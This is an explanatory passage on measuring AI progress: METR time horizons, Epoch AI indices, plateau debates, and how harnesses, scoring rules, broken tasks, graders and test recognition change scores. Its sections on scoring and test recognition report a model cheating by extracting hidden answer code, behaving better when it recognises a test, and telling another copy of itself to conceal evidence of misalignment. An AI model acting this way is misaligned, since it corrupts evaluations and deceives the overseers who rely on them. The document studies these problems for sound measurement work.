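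For three of the four measures, accelerating curves predicted better than a straight line. The best predictor used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. It had an advantage, because Epoch AI split the data this way already knowing that reasoning models had succeeded. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth.

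WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setup that developers have trained them for less heavily. But the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a test on it has little power to detect a break.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. Their model is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. Its growth rate is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, the rate is still 90% of its starting value, so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling's height. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half.

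METR had also fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025, using 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The results may differ partly because METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizon itself. An error of 10% is half a minute for a five-minute horizon and 15 minutes for a horizon of two and a half hours. Their fit squares these errors, so the second counts 900 times as much. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, which METR measures least precisely.

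Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. As they acknowledge, this comparison is unfair, because METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it.

This simple sigmoid has a ceiling of twice its value at the inflection point, so later measurements can contradict it. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original tests, so the ceiling should be no higher than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of about five hours. One uncertain measurement cannot rule out the curve, but the ECI also kept rising in a straight line until at least June 2026. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale closely tracks the logarithm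 of METR's horizon (R² of 0.85), so steady growth in the index suggests continued exponential growth in the horizon.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, in which an AI system's horizon is the product of a base capability and a contribution from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. In this account, the apparent exponential trend is a series of separate advances, and growth will stop unless another breakthrough comes. They present this as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast and do not claim to have refuted that forecast.

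The competing views make different predictions:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid (Ge and colleagues) | Horizon levels off at no more than about 4.5 hours |
| Base and reasoning sigmoids (Ge and colleagues) | Close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then levels off |
| METR's trend since 2019 | About 19 hours by the end of 2026 |
| METR's trend since 2024 | About 115 hours by the end of 2026 |
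| *METR time horizons now 10x/year* | Fast growth, returning to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models | An ECI of 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 |

Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from the success of its own attempts. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slowdown because developers can no longer expand this training so quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

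None of the eight curves in Epoch AI's comparison levels off, so its evidence for an acceleration is not direct evidence against a plateau. Adding a sigmoid, which does level off, to the same forecasting test could settle more of the dispute. However, the version with two sigmoids gives nearly the same forecast as exponential growth until about July 2026, so only models released after that can distinguish the two.

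### Fewer independent observations than models

Developers build new models from old ones, so an idea that puts one model above the trend line usually helps the next one too. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set records on the ECI. Two of them, o3 and o3-pro, are versions of the same system, as are GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. But formulas for trend breaks usually treat each model's distance from the line as an independent random draw.

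If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of ρ, n models give roughly as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 17 models in TasteVal would count as about six. Positively correlated residuals tend to stay above or below the trend for several models in a row, which can look like a break. Jaffe and Sherburn drew residuals independently in their simulation, which removes the correlation and makes the p-value too small. Their F of 26.5 is large enough that the break could remain significant despite some correlation, and a simulation that preserved the correlation would show how much.

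Keeping only the models that set records creates another bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured score is too high by chance. The more models developers release, the more likely such a score becomes. Suppose measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.8 ECI points, about what Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro implies. The highest score among four equally capable models will be 1.9 points too high on average, and the highest among 16 will be 3.2 points too high. Quadrupling the number of releases would therefore raise the record by 1.3 points even if capabilities didn't improve. At 14 points a year, that is about five weeks of progress, far too little to explain the whole acceleration.

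A fit to records also leaves out the time since the last record. In the September data, the latest record was from 9 June, so the fit did not reflect the 12 weeks that followed. To check how much such choices matter, Epoch AI also fitted its eight curves to the best score available on each day, and separately to the main numbered releases from three large developers, and reached the same conclusions.

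The trend can change when researchers include different models. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia's summary, METR's trend figure was higher than the one Anthropic published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

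Combining series with different growth rates can make the total accelerate even if each one grows at a constant rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at revenue, which avoids the problems of benchmarks. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten times, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

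Suppose one company's revenue starts at 90 and multiplies by 3.5 each year, while another's starts at 10 and multiplies by 10 each year. Their combined revenue multiplies by 4.2 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third, although neither company's growth has accelerated. Progress at the frontier can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving kind of model overtakes a slower-improving one. The acceleration is real for anyone who uses the best model available, but no single line of models has sped up.

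Agreement between several indices is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Epoch AI's mathematics index includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also three of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran for the work by Ho and colleagues. If developers train heavily for these benchmarks, both indices will rise faster. Averaging two equally precise estimates reduces the standard error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

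METR's tasks provide a more independent check because METR built and timed them separately. Converting the slopes found by Ho and colleagues into time horizons gives doubling times of about 6.4 months before April 2024 and 3.3 months afterwards, similar to METR's figures. But Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's data, which partly explains the match in level, and METR tested many of the same models. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

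## A change in the model or a change in the measurement

Daily trackers and trend lines both work best when the test stays the same while the model changes. In practice, testers update their software, repair tasks and switch to newer graders, and each of these can move a score. Leaving noise aside,

observed change = change in the system + change in the measurement

Suppose the coding assistant solves 56% of its 50 fixed tasks. The tester then adopts a new harness in the same week that the provider releases a new version of the assistant, and the score rises to 64%. The eight points could come entirely from the assistant or entirely from the harness, or the harness could have added 12 points while the assistant got four points worse. A thousand more runs would make the 64% more precise, but they couldn't separate the two effects because every run would include both changes.

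### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in two harnesses, published on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

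| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The difference ranges from 36 to 81 points for a single model, so adding a fixed number would not convert scores from one harness to the other.

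Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra still leads, but by 55 points rather than 92. The other 37 points appear only when the harness changes along with the model.

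Either harness can support a good evaluation history. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. ARC Prize now reports results from both and labels them.

### Scoring rules

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often tried to cheat by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

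| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

All three rows come from the same runs, yet the gap between the first and last equals about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Treating the attempts as missing is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

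Using one scoring rule throughout does not solve the problem either. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, even on a task the model could have solved honestly, so more cheating can look like less ability. Better detection can have the same effect. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and it believes the wording of prompts and tasks also influences how often models cheat.

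### The statistical model

The formula that turns results into a time horizon is also part of the measurement. METR assumes that a model completes a task of length t with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that until March its software also penalised high values of β, which made all the curves slightly too shallow.

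When a model solves most of the tasks, its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest ones, so a shallow curve exaggerates its horizon. If a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 4^(1/β) hours, which is 4 hours for a β of 1 and 5.7 hours for a β of 0.8. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress if horizons double every 131 days. The correction affected earlier models less, so it also slightly changed the trend.

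Other choices matter more. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without those few failures on easy tasks, the formula fitted a steeper curve. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the same model's horizon by 40%. METR found that most reasonable alternatives give results within its published intervals, which are very wide.

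A change of formula is the easiest kind to correct for, because the tester can recalculate the whole history from stored results. A new scoring rule is nearly as easy if the tester has kept full records of what each model did.

### Faulty tasks

Faulty tasks can distort a history even if nobody changes them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one task's tests require a function name that the task description never mentions.

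That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, which looked like a slowdown. On the other 418 tasks alone, the same results would be a rise from 89.6% to 96.8%, and the failure rate would have fallen by more than two thirds.

However, models solved some of the faulty tasks, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. GPT-5.2 and two models from other companies could also reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The total score doesn't show whether impossible tasks hide more progress than leaked answers falsely add.

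OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best model scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks could contribute only 70 points, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete repairs, and others reject correct ones. Fixing the benchmark could therefore lower or raise the score of a model that has not changed.

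### Computing resources

To measure the effect of the test machines, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. Scores under the two differed by six points, and this gap had two causes.

Allowing up to three times the recommended resources made the test more reliable. Machine errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40), because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit made the test easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four points, because the agent could install large software libraries and run programs that needed a lot of memory.

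The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. The effect can also differ between models. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of libraries, which fails when memory is short. Others write the mathematics themselves. A change in memory would then look like a change in the models that install the libraries.

Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than three points between models unless the test setups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running tasks with ample spare resources to find limits that do not affect the scores. Anthropic has also noticed, but not measured, variation in pass rates with the time of day, probably because of server traffic. A daily tracker can reduce this problem by spreading its runs over the day.

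### Graders that change

Essays and research proposals have no automatic test of correctness, so testers often use a language model to mark them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays. The models included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and in all five the newer model gave significantly different marks on average. The largest difference was 133 points on a scale of 1,000. If a school switched between those two models, its average mark would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before.

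The direction of the change is hard to predict. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that newer versions of Claude Opus and Gemini accepted far fewer scientific papers than older ones, with the accepted share falling by 52 and 53 points. But Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a newer version of Qwen, an open-weight model, marked research proposals more generously. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

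- **Origin.** The new grader gives higher or lower marks overall but keeps the same order. A formula can convert the old marks.
- **Order.** The new grader ranks the answers differently. No formula can fix this, because two answers with the same old mark may now have different ones, so the tester has to mark the old answers again.
- **Resolution.** The new grader stops distinguishing good answers from bad. The tester should not use it for that task.

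The last of these happened with Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a tester who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

A measurement can change even when the tester keeps the tasks, harness and grader exactly the same. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

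(1 − r)b + rc

where r is the share of test runs it recognises, b is its rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test, and c is its rate when it does. Suppose b is 10% and c is zero. A version that recognises 5% of test runs will misbehave in 9.5% of them, and one that recognises half will misbehave in 5%. The measured rate nearly halves although behaviour in ordinary use stays at 10%. A larger test would only make this misleading improvement more statistically significant.

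*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which both open and commercial models could tell tests from ordinary use. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the results were unreliable.

A tester could discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The remaining runs would also come disproportionately from the most realistic tasks, so they might not be comparable with earlier results. A tester could instead intervene in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who found that this can weaken test-aware behaviour and make outputs more like those in ordinary use. If misbehaviour rises after the intervention, the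 original result was probably too favourable. However, the method requires access to the model's internals and may alter other behaviour.

Test recognition also makes a fall in recorded misbehaviour ambiguous. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, which could have learned to evade detection. It thinks that distinguishing real improvement from evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

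### A bridging run

The tester who changed harnesses can separate the two effects by running the old version of the assistant in the new harness. Suppose this bridging run gives 61%:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 56% | 61% |
| New version | Not tested | 64% |

Switching to the new harness raised the old version's score by five points, and the new version scores three points higher than the old one in the new harness.

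The bridging run is also noisy. Suppose the 56% and 64% each come from 1,000 attempts and the 61% comes from 200, with the same mix of easy and hard tasks as in earlier examples. The standard errors are 1.1 points for each of the two larger runs and 2.6 for the bridging run. The original eight-point rise has a standard error of √(1.1² + 1.1²), or 1.6 points, so it is clearly more than chance. The three-point improvement in the assistant has a standard error of √(1.1² + 2.6²), or 2.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 8.5.

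With 1,000 attempts in the bridging run, the interval would narrow to between −0.2 and 6.2 points. Detecting a three-point improvement 80% of the time would take about 2,300 attempts for each version. A quick check with the old model can therefore reveal a large change in the measurement, but it has too few attempts to measure a small change in the system. Any error in the bridging score also shifts the two estimates in opposite directions. If the 61% is two points too high, the tester overestimates the effect of the harness by two points and underestimates the assistant's improvement by the same amount.

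METR had to separate two changes in the measurement in January 2026, when it revised its tasks and moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 for all four combinations:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new software shortened the horizon by 17% on the old tasks but lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks lengthened it by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Together, the two changes lengthened the horizon by 27%, but how much of that comes from the tasks depends on which software is used for the comparison. Some of this difference may be noise, although METR's task-by-task comparison showed that o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks.

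When a benchmark changes, testers can also compare models on the tasks that both versions share. METR left 102 tasks unchanged when it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. But these include at most 14 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the long tasks are the most useful for comparing the newest models.

Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes how to reduce reruns by giving each task a version number. If a repair does not meaningfully affect scores, testers keep the old results. If only the scoring has changed, they regrade the saved work. They rerun the models only on tasks whose environment has changed significantly.

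### Controls that stay fixed

Testers don't need a bridge if they keep the same versions of everything, but they can do this only while those versions are available. Sunkavalli lost access to one grader, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the study. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may retire or update models without notice. An unchanged benchmark also keeps its faults, and its answers have more time to leak into training data.

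To guard against changes in the measurement, the tester can download an open-weight model, keep its parameters fixed and run it as a control alongside the assistant each time. If the assistant's score falls by eight points and the control's by five, the best estimate of the change in the assistant is a fall of three points. With equal noise in both, subtracting the control's change doubles the variance, so the tester needs twice as many attempts from each model for the same precision.

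The control must also respond to changes in the test in the same way the assistant does. A small model that never installs large libraries would not reveal a shortage of memory, and a control on the tester's own machine cannot reveal delays on the provider's servers.

For graders, the control is a set of answers that people have already marked. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had a grader re-mark one of 200 such answers after every five new answers from a product. A betting test monitored the gap between the grader's marks and the human ones. The answers never change, so only a change in the grader can move this gap. If the test raises an alarm before a separate monitor reports a fall in quality, or soon afterwards, Li's rule attributes the reported fall to the grader.

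When Li replaced one Gemini grader with a slightly more generous one, the method detected the change in all 60 simulations on one set of data and 50 of 60 on another. This was a weak test of attribution, because the quality monitor checked only for falls, which a more generous grader cannot cause. Instructing a grader to be stricter was a better test, and the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 simulations on the first set of data.

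The method depends on re-marking often enough. In simulations with a large artificial drop in the marks, Li also tried using 50 human-marked answers and re-marking one of them after every 20 new answers. The quality monitor then usually raised its alarm long before the grader test did, and the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 simulations.

Sunkavalli found that a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes of grader, though the smallest change needed about 100. Recalibrating the marks against human marks reduced the false decline from 133 points to 0.1, but did not remove the graders' disagreements about individual essays.

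### When the old model is gone

A bridging run is impossible once the provider has withdrawn the old model. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for *Time Horizon 1.1*, partly because some were no longer available. For a missing model, a tester can only estimate the effect of new conditions from models that ran under both. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Ratio |
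|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 0.93 |

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives a conversion factor of 0.94. The logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.27, so their average has a standard error of 0.27/√5, or 0.12. Because there are only five models, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, which gives a range of 0.67 to 1.31 for the factor.

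Suppose a retired model had a horizon of 100 minutes in Vivaria. The best estimate for Inspect is 94 minutes, but this model may respond to the software differently from the average. Its standard error must include the spread between models, which makes it 0.27 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.30. The 95% interval then runs from 41 to 212 minutes. (METR's published intervals are no substitute, because they include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which was the same in both runs.)

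An error in the conversion factor shifts every retired model's converted horizon in the same direction, so converting more models doesn't average it out. If the true factor were 0.80 instead of 0.94, all the converted horizons would be too long, and progress from those models to newer ones would look slower than it was.

A single factor may also be wrong for models of different ability. The move to *Time Horizon 1.1* lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% but raised GPT-5's by 55%. These changes are largely why METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the two fits used mostly the same models.

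Testers can run old models under new conditions before those models are retired. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks in Vivaria before the two models were withdrawn, but it has no results for them in Inspect. Testers can still apply a new scoring rule, grader or formula to a retired model's saved work, but they cannot find out what the model would have done with a different harness, more memory or new tasks.

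## Finding the cause of a change

A bridging run can show that an assistant itself has got worse, but not why, if the provider shortened its thinking time, rewrote its instructions and moved it to new servers in the same month. Climate scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because several influences on the climate act at once and the temperature record is short and noisy. They can't rerun the last century without greenhouse gases to isolate a cause, whereas a company can often rerun last month's software to do so.

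The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, also separates detection, which shows a change without explaining it, from attribution, which establishes the most likely causes with a stated level of confidence. Certainty about a cause would require a controlled experiment on the climate. In practice, the panel accepts a combination of causes as an explanation if the change is consistent with their expected effects and inconsistent with plausible explanations that omit an important cause. *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010) defines attribution as evaluating how much each of several causes contributed.

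### Looking for an expected pattern

Different causes should leave different patterns in the data. Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, showed how to look for one expected pattern in many noisy measurements. The method gives each measurement a weight and adds them up. The weights that produce the highest signal-to-noise ratio are

f = C⁻¹g

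where g is the expected pattern and C is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise in each measurement is independent, this means dividing each expected change by the variance of its noise.

Suppose a tester suspects that a coding assistant now spends less time thinking, and expects this to lower its scores on two sets of tasks by 4 points each. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 points on the first set and 8 on the second. The plain average of the two scores has a signal of 4 points and noise of 4.1, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 1.0. Hasselmann's formula gives the first set 16 times the weight of the second, which raises the ratio to 2.1.

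The tester has to specify the pattern before looking at the data. *Multi-pattern fingerprint method for detection and attribution of climate change* (Hasselmann, 1997) considers a change of two standard deviations in one known direction, which is significant at the 95% level. Without a predicted direction, a joint test of ten independent measurements would give the same change a confidence level below 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and a test of 100 would give it one below 0.6%. The exact figure for ten measurements is about 5%. Someone who checks an assistant's speed, reply length, error messages and scores for any sign of trouble can therefore miss a change that a narrower test would find.

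### How much each cause contributed

When there are several possible causes, climate scientists fit all their patterns at once:

observed change = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + noise

Each X is a fingerprint, the pattern that a cause should produce, and each β is a scaling factor estimated from the data. In *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution*, Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024) count a fingerprint as detected if the confidence interval for its scaling factor excludes zero. If the interval also includes one, the change is about as large as the proposed cause should have produced, which supports attribution.

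Suppose the assistant's provider shortened its thinking time and also limited the length of its replies. From earlier experiments, the tester knows what each change should do:

| | Long tasks | Short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of less thinking time | −8 points | −2 points |
| Expected effect of shorter replies | −2 points | −6 points |
| Observed change | −9 points | −5 points |

The scaling factors that fit these numbers are 1.0 for thinking time and 0.5 for shorter replies. If the noise in each observed change has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% intervals are 0.4 to 1.6 for thinking time and −0.2 to 1.2 for shorter replies. The tester has detected the effect of less thinking time, and it is the expected size. The second interval includes both zero and one, so shorter replies may have had their full expected effect or none.

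This works only if the possible causes are expected to change the scores in clearly different proportions. If shorter replies were expected to lower the scores by 6 and 2 points, almost in proportion to the 8 and 2 for thinking time, the standard error of the first scaling factor would rise from 0.3 to 3.2. The data would still show that the assistant had got worse, but not which change was responsible.

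Risser and colleagues had this problem when they analysed global temperatures from 1900 to 2015. The warming influence of greenhouse gases and the cooling influence of industrial particles grew together, so the researchers could not tell their effects apart. They added the two into a single human influence and estimated that it had warmed the planet by 1.03°C, with a 95% interval of 0.95 to 1.11. They also reported 1.30°C of warming from the gases and 0.27°C of cooling from the particles. But they got both figures by multiplying each known influence by the same coefficient, so the split assumes that a unit of either influence has the same effect.

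A scaling factor close to one does not prove that the proposed cause is correct. A server fault that lowered scores by 9 points on long tasks and 5 on short ones would fit the example just as well. Hasselmann attributes a change to a cause only if the data reject all the other candidates on a list. He warns that scientists can never rule out a cause they overlooked, so the method can rank only the causes on the list.

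### Disputes about the noise

Besides a complete list of causes, the regression needs fingerprints with the right shape, effects that add together and a reliable estimate of the noise. The noise in climate data is the natural variability that would occur without any outside influence. The temperature record is too short to measure this variability well, and it also contains the effects of outside influences. Scientists therefore usually estimate the noise from long simulations in which those influences stay fixed.

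If the simulations vary too little, ordinary variation can look like a detected change. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, warned that climate models probably show too little variation at small scales, and that optimising the signal-to-noise ratio makes the problem worse because it gives the most weight to measurements that seem to have little noise. The usual safeguard is to compare the variation the regression leaves unexplained with the simulated noise. The IPCC does not consider an analysis credible if the unexplained variation is implausibly large, since the analysis may lack an important cause or have underestimated the noise.

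The choice of simulation can greatly affect how unlikely it seems that a change arose by chance. *Robust detection of forced warming* (Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2021) found that the standard deviation of natural 40-year temperature trends differed between climate models by up to a factor of ten. The observed warming of 0.76°C from 1980 to 2019 was at least five standard deviations in the steadier models but only about two in some of the more variable ones. At two standard deviations, chance would still be an unlikely explanation, but it could not be dismissed.

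Sippel and colleagues responded by building a fingerprint that depends less on natural variation. Their method penalises any fingerprint whose errors rise and fall with slow natural swings in temperature. This makes the fingerprint somewhat less accurate when the models' estimates of the noise are right, but protects against estimates that are too low. They derived fingerprints from models with little natural variation and tested them on more variable ones. In a second experiment, they artificially increased the slow variation. They could still detect the warming after doubling that variation. Using the median variability across models, they concluded that outside influences very probably caused at least 85% of the warming.

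This answers the objection for global warming over 40 years, but the simulations are a less reliable guide to smaller regions. Wills, Deser and colleagues, in *Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)*, compared 30 methods for separating outside influences from natural variation. They first tested the methods on simulated climates, where they could find the right answer by averaging many runs of the same model. Methods that did equally well on these tests gave widely different answers for the real world. It remains hard to tell how much of the past change in the North Atlantic was natural. A tracker that catches artificial drops in its own data has passed a similar test, but real faults may look different.

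### The cause of a single event

A fingerprint explains a change in a whole series, but people often want to know what caused one event. Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004) quotes the climate scientists Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen on the deadly heatwave in Europe in 2003. They called it "an ill-posed question" whether human influence had caused the heatwave in a simple sense, because almost any such event could have happened by chance in an unchanged climate. They asked instead how much human influence had changed the probability of a heatwave at least that severe.

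Two numbers express the answer. If P₁ is the probability of the event with the cause and P₀ its probability without it, then

probability ratio = P₁/P₀

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P₀/P₁

The IPCC describes the attributable fraction as the share of current risk attributable to past emissions. According to a summary by the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, Stott and colleagues found that human influence had at least doubled the risk, which means a probability ratio of at least 2 and an attributable fraction of at least 50%.

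Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files the day after an update. The provider runs 1,000 similar sessions with each version. The new version deletes files in ten sessions and the old version in two, so the probability ratio is 5 and the attributable fraction is 80%. With so few deletions, the exact method for comparing two counts gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 47 for the ratio and 6% to 98% for the fraction. Most of the uncertainty comes from the old version's two deletions. Climate studies have a similar difficulty. University of Oxford slides on the 2003 heatwave describe P₀ as more uncertain than P₁.

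The attributable fraction can differ from the probability that the update caused this particular deletion. If the update only added new ways to fail, it would have caused about eight of the ten deletions. But it might instead have fixed the fault behind the old version's two deletions and introduced another that caused all ten. Both cases would produce the same counts, so the provider would have to read each session's records to tell them apart.

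If an event is too rare to count, scientists can sometimes attribute it to a cause in two steps. Hegerl and colleagues give the example of a rare type of heatwave, whose frequency may not have changed detectably even though average temperatures have. If average temperature strongly affects the chance of such a heatwave, a detected rise in the average is evidence that the risk has risen too. A provider could likewise argue that an update raised the risk of incidents by showing that it increased an agent's near misses and, separately, that near misses lead to incidents. The conclusion is generally no stronger than the weaker of the two steps.

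Attribution is also vulnerable to selection bias, because people usually look for a cause only after something unusual has happened. The IPCC warns that this makes it hard to judge an event's significance from the same data that prompted the question. Suppose an assistant attempts 50 new tasks a day and its true success rate stays at 56%. Over eight weeks, its worst weekly score will on average be 3.8 percentage points below that rate. Someone who searches the provider's release notes for that week may well find an update to blame. To avoid this, Hegerl and colleagues advise choosing data based on where an effect should appear, rather than where one seems to have appeared.

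### Running the world without the cause

Risser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence for a cause. Interventional evidence comes from comparing what happens with the cause and without it, which in climate science requires a simulation. Predictive evidence shows that the suspected cause comes first and helps to predict the outcome better than the outcome's own past does. Predictive evidence is easier to obtain and needs no simulation, but a hidden third factor can produce it even when the suspected cause has no effect.

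People outside an AI company usually have only predictive evidence. They can compare dates in the release notes with scores on a tracker, but the company may make several changes on the same day and announce only one. The company can get interventional evidence by running the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks. It can also measure the noise by repeating runs of an unchanged system, so it doesn't need to simulate the noise or what the scores would have been without the change.

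An ablation removes one component of a system and measures the effect. As with a bridging run, detecting a three-point effect takes about 2,300 attempts with the component and 2,300 without it. If the tester suspects three changes and their effects add, the tester can spread the same 4,600 attempts evenly over all eight combinations of the changes. Each change is present in half the attempts, so this design measures all three effects as precisely as a separate ablation would measure one.

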